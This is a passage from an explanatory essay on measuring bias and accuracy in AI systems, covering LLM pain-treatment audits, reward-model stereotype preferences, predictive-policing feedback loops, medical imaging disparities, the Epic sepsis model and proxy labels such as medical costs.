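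A care manager who reads only the summary could easily conclude that the man needs more help, and English councils allocate care by need. Rickman did not test whether managers would decide differently. Llama 3 had also produced the swapped notes, which might conceivably have given it an advantage, although he kept only pairs that matched in number of sentences and sentence length.

### Null results and the noise in a model's answers

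Pain is a good test case because people have a poor record of judging it fairly. Young and Matthews cite a well-known experiment in which half of the White medical students and junior doctors accepted false claims about how Black and White people's bodies differ. Those who accepted the claims rated a Black patient's pain lower. The older language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 also recommended significantly different pain treatment for different groups when researchers tested them on a set of cases called Q-Pain.

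In November 2026 Young and Matthews tested 17 newer models, some at more than one setting, on 50 of the Q-Pain cases and six of their own. They combined four races with two sexes, and either stated the patient's identity or hinted at it with a name. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, none of their 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in estimated pain was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 10. Using names did not reveal a bias that was hidden when the case stated the patient's race, although Young and Matthews had expected that it might.

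The results for opioids are less certain. In 9 of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out a difference of more than ten percentage points in how often a model offered the drug. With a weaker correction, applied within each model separately, six differences remained, all favouring Black patients. Most of the models were also small or old by late 2026, so the strongest models may behave differently. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One model gave the White man the high dose in 6% of its responses, and another in 93%.

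Other recent tests found large effects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that adding a short demographic description to the start of medical questions changed 1,097 of the models' 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. The direction of the changes varied from model to model. For MedGemma, Google's medical model, the researchers could classify 68 changes by direction, and 47 of those were towards more aggressive care.

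A figure like 20.3% is hard to interpret on its own, because language models often give different answers to the same question. Young and Matthews describe research in which six models changed their answers to an identical prompt between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time. If a fifth of a model's answers change when the prompt is simply repeated, seeing a fifth change after a patient's race is added is little evidence that race made the difference. In their own experiment, changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than repeating the question did, but only by a median of half a percentage point.

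This may explain some of the disagreement between studies, but probably not all of it. Omar and colleagues found differences in consistent directions, which random changes would not produce, and these differences remained after correction. They also covered many more backgrounds, which matters because a test limited to race and sex can miss other harmful effects. In another audit that Young and Matthews describe, homelessness, a psychiatric history and substance use all led to harmful changes in the priority given to emergency patients, whereas race, language and insurance did not.

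The bias a test finds also depends on the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, found that Qwen estimated that women needed less pain medication than men. Young and Matthews, who tested several versions of Qwen among other models, found no consistent difference between women and men in estimated pain. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test of hiring, lending and medical triage, none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking a model to rate applicants instead of ranking them affected the results about as much as the names did.

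So undertreatment of women or Black patients is still a problem with language models, but it can't be generalized to all of them. A hospital that wants to know about its own system should probably follow Young and Matthews's advice and test the exact model and settings it uses.

### What training on human ratings changes

The change from GPT-3 to the newer models suggests that something in the later training suppresses at least some of what a model learns from text. Training on human ratings is the obvious candidate, but the newer models also differ in size, data and much else, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

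Developers usually have people compare a limited number of answers, rather than rate every one. They use these comparisons to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. The reward model, too, learns from past decisions, so if the raters did not notice a stereotype, or liked it, the model will tend to give high scores to answers that contain it.

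In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 such models and examined five leading ones closely. In one test, they gave each model a short context with two continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. The leading models scored the continuation that went against the stereotype higher when it was about race or religion, but scored the stereotyped one higher when it was about gender or jobs. These opposite biases can nearly cancel out when combined, so that a model with both gets an overall bias score close to zero and looks neutral.

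Across 24 reward models, those with higher scores on the field's standard benchmark tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52). They tended, if anything, to avoid gender stereotypes less (−0.37), so a high benchmark score was not a reliable sign that a model avoided stereotypes.

Raters and developers may have paid more attention to racism and religious hatred than to, say, the assumption that a nurse is a woman, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test this explanation. They tested reward models, not the chatbots trained with them, so their results indicate what the training would encourage but not how much it changes the finished chatbot.

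It is also hard to decide what a reward model should prefer. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also offered a choice between irrelevant text and a stereotype that made sense in context. Four of the five leading models chose the stereotype in 87–95% of pairs. This counts against them if the aim is always to avoid stereotypes, but most readers would surely prefer a sentence that makes sense. A model trained to avoid every stereotype might become worse at following what the user is talking about.

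Ratings can also add a skew that the original text did not have. The six differences in favour of Black patients in Young and Matthews's experiment might be an example, if raters had taught the models to be especially careful with patients described as Black. All six appeared when the case stated the patient's race, and no difference remained significant after the same correction when the case gave only a name. This pattern fits the explanation, but six results out of 1,386 are too few to be strong evidence.

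### When outputs become the next training data

When people act on a system's outputs, the results can end up in the records that developers use to train the next version.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records list 12 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Each week, a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the patrol records five more there. After ten weeks, the first district has 62 recorded crimes and the second still has 10. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 55% to 86%, and the program's forecast has appeared correct every week because the police recorded new crimes only where it sent them.

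Lum and Isaac (2016) took a published predictive policing algorithm that did not use race as an input and applied it to police data from Oakland, California. They found that it would target Black people for drug crimes at about twice the rate of White people, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. When they simulated adding the resulting arrests to the data, policing became more and more concentrated in the same areas.

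Feedback can preserve a skew without making it grow. If the police in the invented example had divided their time in proportion to the records, each district's share would have stayed about the same on average, and recording more crimes would not have corrected the skew. Selection can also leave errors uncorrected. An applicant whom St George's rejected never got the chance to show there that she would have made a good doctor, so the school's records could not prove the program wrong.

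Language models' outputs can become training data for new models, because people publish what chatbots write and developers collect text from the web. Care services already use language models to write and summarise notes, and a future system could easily learn from those notes. If Gemma had written them, the women in the records would seem less ill than they were, and readers could not tell from the summaries what was missing. The invented patient records with the wrong shares of women and men could cause a similar problem if someone used them in place of real ones.

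Developers can weaken these loops. Ensign and colleagues (2017) showed that a policing program can avoid a runaway loop, at least in a simulation, if it learns only from crimes that were surprising given its own forecasts. Crimes that police find where the program sent them then have little effect on its later forecasts. More simply, a care service can keep the original notes and train any later system on those.

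## Accuracy depends on which people and cases are in the data

A care service choosing a language model or a hospital choosing X-ray software will probably look first at each system's overall accuracy. That figure is an average over everyone in the reference dataset, so it depends on who those people are.

### Overall accuracy as a weighted average

Imagine a program that reads handwritten forms. It reads 95% of right-handed people's forms correctly but only 60% of left-handed people's, perhaps because their writing slants differently. The developers test it on 900 right-handed people and 100 left-handed people. It gets 855 + 60 = 915 forms right, so its accuracy is 91.5%. With 500 people from each group it would get 475 + 300 = 775 right, or 77.5%, although the program is exactly the same. In general,

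overall accuracy = *w*₁ × *a*₁ + *w*₂ × *a*₂ + …,

where *w* is each group's share of the test set and *a* is the accuracy for that group.

These shares can determine which of two programs looks better. Suppose a second program reads 93% of right-handed people's forms correctly and 75% of left-handed people's.

| Test set | Original program | Rival program |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right-handed, 100 left-handed | 91.5% | 91.2% |
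| 500 right-handed, 500 left-handed | 77.5% | 84.0% |

On the 900/100 test, the original program scores 0.3 points higher, even though it is 15 points worse for left-handed people. Both test sets are valid. About one person in ten is left-handed, so 91.5% is a good forecast of the share of forms a tax office could process correctly, but it is much too high for a left-handed taxpayer's form.

The same arithmetic applies to cases as well as people. If a test set contains few examples of rare diseases, scans from old machines or photographs taken at night, a model can do badly on them and still have high overall accuracy.

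### Learning less about a group, and hiding the errors

A group that makes up a small share of the data can suffer in two separate ways.

Training lowers the average penalty over all the examples. Suppose a change to the program lowers the penalty by 0.02 for each right-handed person and raises it by 0.15 for each left-handed person. With nine right-handers to every left-hander, the average still falls by (0.9 × 0.02) − (0.1 × 0.15) = 0.003, so training favours the change. The program also has fewer examples from which to learn what is distinctive about left-handed writing.

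The other problem arises in testing. If left-handed people are a tenth of the test cases, raising accuracy for them from 60% to 80% raises the overall figure by only two points, which gives developers little incentive to do the work. Developers who measure each group separately may still learn little from a small one. If the program reads 60 of 100 left-handed forms correctly, its true accuracy for left-handers could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. If it reads six of ten correctly, the range is roughly 30% to 90%.

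Adding left-handed people to the training set might fix the problem, but nobody could be sure without also adding them to the test set, which would reveal the problem but not fix it. A group doesn't necessarily get worse results because it is a minority in the test data. *Real-World Validation of an AI-Based Opportunistic Osteoporosis Risk Stratification Tool* tested software that looks for osteoporosis on chest X-rays. Most of the patients were men, but the software performed better for women, with an AUC of 0.849.

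### Face analysis

The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In two existing benchmarks, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. *Intersectionality Goes Analytical* (2022) explains that they aimed to represent each combination of sex and skin colour equally. IBM's program classified 87.9% of the portraits correctly overall, but its accuracy was 99.7% for lighter-skinned men and 65.3% for darker-skinned women. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women.

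The companies responded, and when Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon, which had not been in the original test, had an error rate of 31.4%.

An improvement on one set of photographs may not carry over to another. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) used a different collection, called MORPH, to test Amazon's and Microsoft's services and a program the researchers had trained themselves. All three were least accurate for African-American women.

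It is also unclear what causes these programs' errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) points out that the early tests did not investigate why they occurred. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes work by Muthukumar, who concluded that skin type itself had a minimal effect. If that is right, skin colour indicates which people the programs fail on but doesn't explain the failures.

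### Skin images

Skin colour matters more directly in dermatology, because the same disease can look different on light and dark skin. According to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, the main public image collections contain far too few pictures of dark skin.

Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) built a test set of 656 images from Stanford's clinics, with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses and similar numbers of patients with light and dark skin. They ran three existing algorithms on it. One, trained on the public HAM10000 collection, had an AUC of 0.72 for the lightest skin types and 0.57 for the darkest. All three did worse than their developers had reported and were weak on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin.

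A later meta-analysis of 18 studies, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, reports a much more encouraging pooled AUC of about 0.88, but accuracy still tended to be lower for darker skin and fell substantially on images from smartphones or community clinics. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a similar drop in an international competition. The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight however rare it is, of 82.0% on images from a familiar source and 58.8% on a set designed to resemble the variety of real clinics. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially hard to identify.

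These comparisons also depend on how researchers sort patients into groups. Most use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that the scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone and that later work has questioned how consistently people apply it. If raters often put the same patient in different categories, the measured gap in accuracy between light and dark skin will probably be smaller than the real one.

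### Missed diagnoses on chest X-rays

When a hospital uses software to prioritize patients, the worst mistake is to call a sick patient healthy, because that patient goes to the back of the queue. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how often this mistake was made for different groups of patients. They trained neural networks on each of three large American collections of chest X-rays, and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients.

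The collection from a Boston hospital recorded the most about its patients. In that collection, the model missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate of missed disease was often even higher for people in two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women.

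A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because 48% of the images in the Boston collection were of women and the model still missed more of their disease. It also gave these patients fewer false alarms than other patients, so it was leaning towards calling them healthy, not simply reading their X-rays less accurately.

The pattern did not hold in the collection from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the model missed disease more often in men and in people over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that the result for people over 80 is based on only 37 relevant images, and that the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

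The choice of measure also affects which group appears to be worse off. Take 1,000 young patients, of whom 100 are ill, and 1,000 old patients, of whom 500 are ill. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Young patients | Old patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients whom the model calls healthy | 40 of 100 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Healthy patients whom it calls healthy | 810 of 900 | 400 of 500 |
| Share of "healthy" results that are wrong | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

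A young patient who is ill is twice as likely to be missed as an older one, but an all-clear is much more reliable for a young patient. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal in their own results, where a smaller share of all-clears were wrong for women than for men, and for younger people than for older ones. For a system that sets priorities, the top row seems more important because it covers the people whose treatment the system would delay.

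The gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a much more general model on the Boston collection. Its rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The group for which a model performs worst can also change with the condition. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes an experiment by Glocker and colleagues in which performance was about 7% below average for women in recognising a clear X-ray, and about 11% below average for Black patients in finding fluid around the lungs.

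The most encouraging result comes from general-purpose chatbots, which showed mostly modest differences between the sexes. In 2026, *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on three sets of 1,500 X-rays, each split equally between women and men and between images with and without the condition. The models differed more from one another. GPT-5.4 was best at ranking the images by likelihood of disease but was extremely conservative about reporting it, whereas Gemini caught more disease and raised more false alarms. The test did not compare races or ages, where earlier research had found some of the widest gaps.

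### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Accuracy can also change when a system moves to another hospital. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to catch early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

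*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested a model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. The model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Part of the drop to 0.63 came from a different definition of sepsis, so the drop does not measure the effect of location alone. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic relied on billing records and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it. He adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

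Comparisons between hospitals are better evidence. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of Epic's sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Across nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

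The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had done this. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. Its AUC was 0.82 at the University of Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, which the model exceeded at Emory and MetroHealth.

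A difference like that between 0.82 and 0.92 could arise even if the model were equally good with every kind of patient. AUC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't, and some of the latter are easy to rule out, such as someone who comes to the emergency department with a sprained ankle and leaves within hours. Suppose that the model ranks a sepsis patient above an easy case 98% of the time and above a hard case 75% of the time. If 30% of the patients without sepsis are easy cases, the AUC is

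0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.82.

If 75% of them are easy, it is 0.92. These shares are invented, but the real hospitals differed in this direction. The median visit lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and almost a day at Michigan. Wong and colleagues also suggest that the model is better at catching sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, which was more common at Emory and MetroHealth.

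On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably without one. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers then compared the sites at a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases, which at Michigan is only about 42% of all sepsis cases. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the scores work, but a hospital manager who wants to know how many sepsis patients the software will catch needs the lower figure.

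To catch that 60%, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and Emory at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients or raise many more false alarms than it expected.

### Test sets that only look the same

Accuracy can change even between datasets that researchers have tried to make identical. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which much image recognition research relied. The researchers followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but the classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. On new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, it was 3 to 15 points lower.

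Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, owing to small differences in how people had selected them. When they kept only the images that people had most consistently matched to their labels, the drop disappeared. They also found evidence against another explanation, that researchers had used the old test images for so many years that their models had become tailored to them. If that were the cause, the latest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Each point of improvement on the old images went with more than a point on the new ones. The old test was still a good guide to which model was better, but not to the percentage of new images a model would get right.

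Hidden processing can make a test too easy, and this is even harder to notice. An MRI scanner records frequency measurements, which a computer turns into an image. Scans are slow, so researchers train systems to reconstruct a good image from only some of the measurements. To test such a system, they need complete raw measurements for comparison, but many public databases contain only finished images. Researchers often turn these images back into artificial "raw" data, delete part of it and see how well their system fills the gap.

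Shimron and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, showed why this misleads. Scanner software has often enlarged the images by filling in missing frequencies with zeros, and databases may have compressed them to save space. The zeros are easy to reconstruct because they contain no detail, and compression discards some of the fine detail that would have been hardest to reconstruct. All three kinds of algorithm in the study appeared to improve as the images became more processed, with errors up to 48% lower in some cases. This improvement would not carry over to measurements from a real scanner. Testing on held-out images would not reveal the problem, because those images have gone through the same processing.

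### When more diverse data helps, and when it does not

The usual remedy for unequal accuracy is to collect more data from the people or places that a system serves badly. This can work well when the training data included too few of them. Daneshjou and colleagues trained two of their algorithms further on the more varied Stanford images, which closed the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin. Epic's second sepsis model probably benefited similarly from being adjusted with each hospital's own records, although Wong and colleagues did not test it without that adjustment.

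However, equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which the Pew Research Center trained several models to identify a person's sex, using equal numbers of images of women and men. Each model was at least somewhat more accurate for one sex than the other. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) attribute gaps between groups of patients to medical data that are noisy, incomplete and imbalanced. Adding patients from underrepresented groups corrects the imbalance but does not make the data less noisy or more complete.

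Sometimes the groups differ in how common the disease is. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray is four times as common in people with a lung disease as in people without it. In an older group, half of whom have the disease, someone with the shadow has an 80% chance of being ill. In a younger group, where one in ten has it, the chance is 31%. A system that can estimate age from the image and flags anyone whose chance of being ill is above 50% will flag the older patient and not the younger one, although their shadows are identical. Adding more young patients to the training data would not change this, because 31% is already the right estimate. A lower threshold would catch more of the young patients who are ill, but it would also cause more false alarms.

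Something like this may have happened in *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, which tested a model that detects obstructed airways from chest X-rays. The model's sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower for Asian patients than for White patients, and its specificity was 14 points higher. Obstruction was also less common among the Asian patients. The researchers found the same pattern in younger adults.

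Faulty equipment is a separate problem, which more data from the same equipment does not fix. In lookKIT (2026), the magazine of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), Nora Weinberger gives the example of the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood and systematically reads too high for Black people. If a hospital added more Black patients to its training data, it would also add more faulty readings. A system could learn to correct them only if the data also included a better measurement, such as oxygen levels from blood samples. Labels can be wrong in the same way. If doctors have missed disease in women, adding more women's records will add more missed diagnoses.

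Weinberger and her colleague Dana Mahr study digital twins, computer models of individual patients on which doctors could try out a treatment first. Weinberger gives heart attacks as an example of a gap that better data could close. A system that learned from studies of men would recognise men's typical symptoms but could overlook a heart attack in a woman with nausea and exhaustion. Mahr and Weinberger reviewed 31 studies of digital twins, though they did not measure the accuracy of any twins themselves. More than a third of the studies never mentioned sex or gender, so readers cannot tell whether the models had learned from women at all.

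## Accuracy depends on what the label stands for

Even when a dataset includes plenty of people from every group, its labels may not record what the developers want to know. Hospital databases don't record how much help a patient needs, and police databases don't record crimes that nobody reported. Developers therefore use proxy labels, which stand in for something harder to measure, such as medical bills for illness or arrests for crime. The system learns to predict the proxy, and its accuracy figure measures how well it predicts the proxy.

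### Whether a label measures the right thing

Social scientists have long worked on this problem. They use the word "construct" for something they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or a teacher's effectiveness, and must infer from things they can, such as test scores. Construct validity is the extent to which the measurements capture the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms blamed on algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurements. Developers easily overlook the mismatch because they tend to treat the two as the same thing.

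Some measures are inconsistent. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a system that judged teachers by their pupils' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. A consistent measure can also be wrong, which is harder to notice. In COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, reoffending means a new arrest within two years. That includes arrests of innocent people and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest.

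If researchers check COMPAS against another risk program that also relies on arrests, the two programs will probably agree even where both are wrong. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such a check can give "a false sense of security". A test on held-out cases has the same weakness, because those cases have the same proxy label as the training data.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. Most of the aspects can be put as simple questions. Do the measurements look plausible? Do they leave out part of the construct, or include something unrelated to it? Do they agree with validated measures, and do they predict things that should be related to the construct? What happens when people act on them? Researchers have begun to ask such questions about language models that grade other models' answers, as in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025).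 But construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026).

### Medical costs as a measure of illness

The best-known case of a misleading proxy comes from software that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. Many hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

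Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusually good access to one such tool's inputs, label and scores, and to the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward the 3% of patients with the highest scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

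To look for bias, Obermeyer and colleagues checked the tool's calibration, which means asking whether people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race:

average outcome (Black patients with score *R*) = average outcome (White patients with score *R*).

The tool predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

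The algorithm's scores were too low for Black patients when judged against illness. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. These measurements are useful confirmation because, unlike a count of conditions, they do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis.

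Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Lack of insurance can't explain this, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to find transport, childcare or time off work, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently or have not earned their trust. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

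Some invented numbers show how the bias arises. Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. Then

number of conditions = predicted cost / spending per condition,

so a predicted cost of $6,000 corresponds to three conditions for the White patient and four for the Black patient. Both predictions may be exactly right. Improving the software's accuracy would not close the gap, because the gap comes from the spending. In the words of Obermeyer and colleagues, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

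To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, in a sample that was about 12% Black.

The 46.5% figure shows how large the gap was, but better software would probably not reach it. This is because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no software could know in advance, and did not add sick White patients from below the cut-off.

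### Three labels for the same patients

Three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained themselves are a fairer guide to what better software could do. The researchers used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. They trained all three models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The first model predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year.

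The table covers the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. The three middle columns give the share of all patients' costs and conditions that this group accounted for.

| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
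| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models does best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so a hospital would choose the first if it compared them on total costs and the last if it compared them on chronic conditions. But the models differ by less than five percentage points on any of these outcomes, while the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last. Someone who looked only at predictive performance would therefore see little reason to worry about the choice of label.

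Doctors had the final say over most patients, so they could have corrected the tool, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Picking patients at random from each level of the score would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have made it 26.9%.

### What happened after the study

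Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the system. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

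The study did not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. On 25 October 2019 New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the complaint was that hospitals used its cost predictions to decide who needed care.

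The company also pointed out that the score was only one of many pieces of information, along with the doctor's knowledge of the patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The enrolment figures make this a weak defence, at least at the hospital in the study. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how people used it, and noted that the study covered a single medical centre. Her question is reasonable for the selection of patients, since other hospitals may have relied on the score less, but the manufacturer's own analysis shows that the bias in the scores was not limited to that centre.

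In December 2019, US senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked five large insurers and two federal agencies what they were doing about biased healthcare algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*. ACSH's *Are Race-Based Medical Algorithms Scapegoats?* describes a federal rule of May 2025 that requires care providers to take steps to identify and fix discriminatory decision tools. In June 2026, Obermeyer was still discussing how far the industry had come, on KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?*.

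Similar proxies are common elsewhere in medicine. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use such systems, describes an index that most American emergency departments use to decide who sees a doctor first. It combines a nurse's judgement with a guess at how many tests and treatments the patient will use, and that guess varies with race and insurance. At one academic medical centre, the index was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

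### Reported knee pain and radiologists' grades

Using a doctor's assessment as the label instead of a bill does not always avoid these problems, as Pierson and colleagues (2021) found when they studied osteoarthritis of the knee. Black patients report much more knee pain than White patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. Researchers had often attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the standard grading scale is decades old and was developed on White British patients, so it may miss some of what makes a knee hurt.

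Pierson and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported, using only their X-rays. The training and tuning data came from 2,877 patients and the test data from another 1,295. The researchers then fitted

pain = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × severity,

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and *b* is the gap in pain that remains between patients whose knees look equally bad. They did this with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity, and again with the network's score.

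| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in pain (points out of 100) | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 | 43% |

The network also explained more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the grades did. Its only input was the X-rays, so they must contain information about pain that the grades leave out. This is true even though the network was trained to predict pain and the radiologists were grading arthritis. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race, so it was not just detecting race. Nobody knows which features it used, and it accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades.

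The choice of patients also mattered. When Pierson and colleagues removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. With racially mixed training sets of the same size, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

In both studies, the usual label made Black patients seem less ill than another measure did, and testing against that label would not have revealed this. A network that copied the radiologists' grades perfectly would have been 100% accurate by those grades and still left 91% of the racial gap in pain unexplained. The studies support each other on the main point, but they are not fully independent because Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both.

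The evidence against using cost as a label is stronger than the evidence against using radiologists' grades. Obermeyer and colleagues could check the tool against blood tests that weren't used in its design, and the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data. Pierson and colleagues used reported pain both to train the network and to judge it. Their closest equivalent to an outside check was the finding that knees with worse scores from the network later tended to get slightly worse grades from radiologists.

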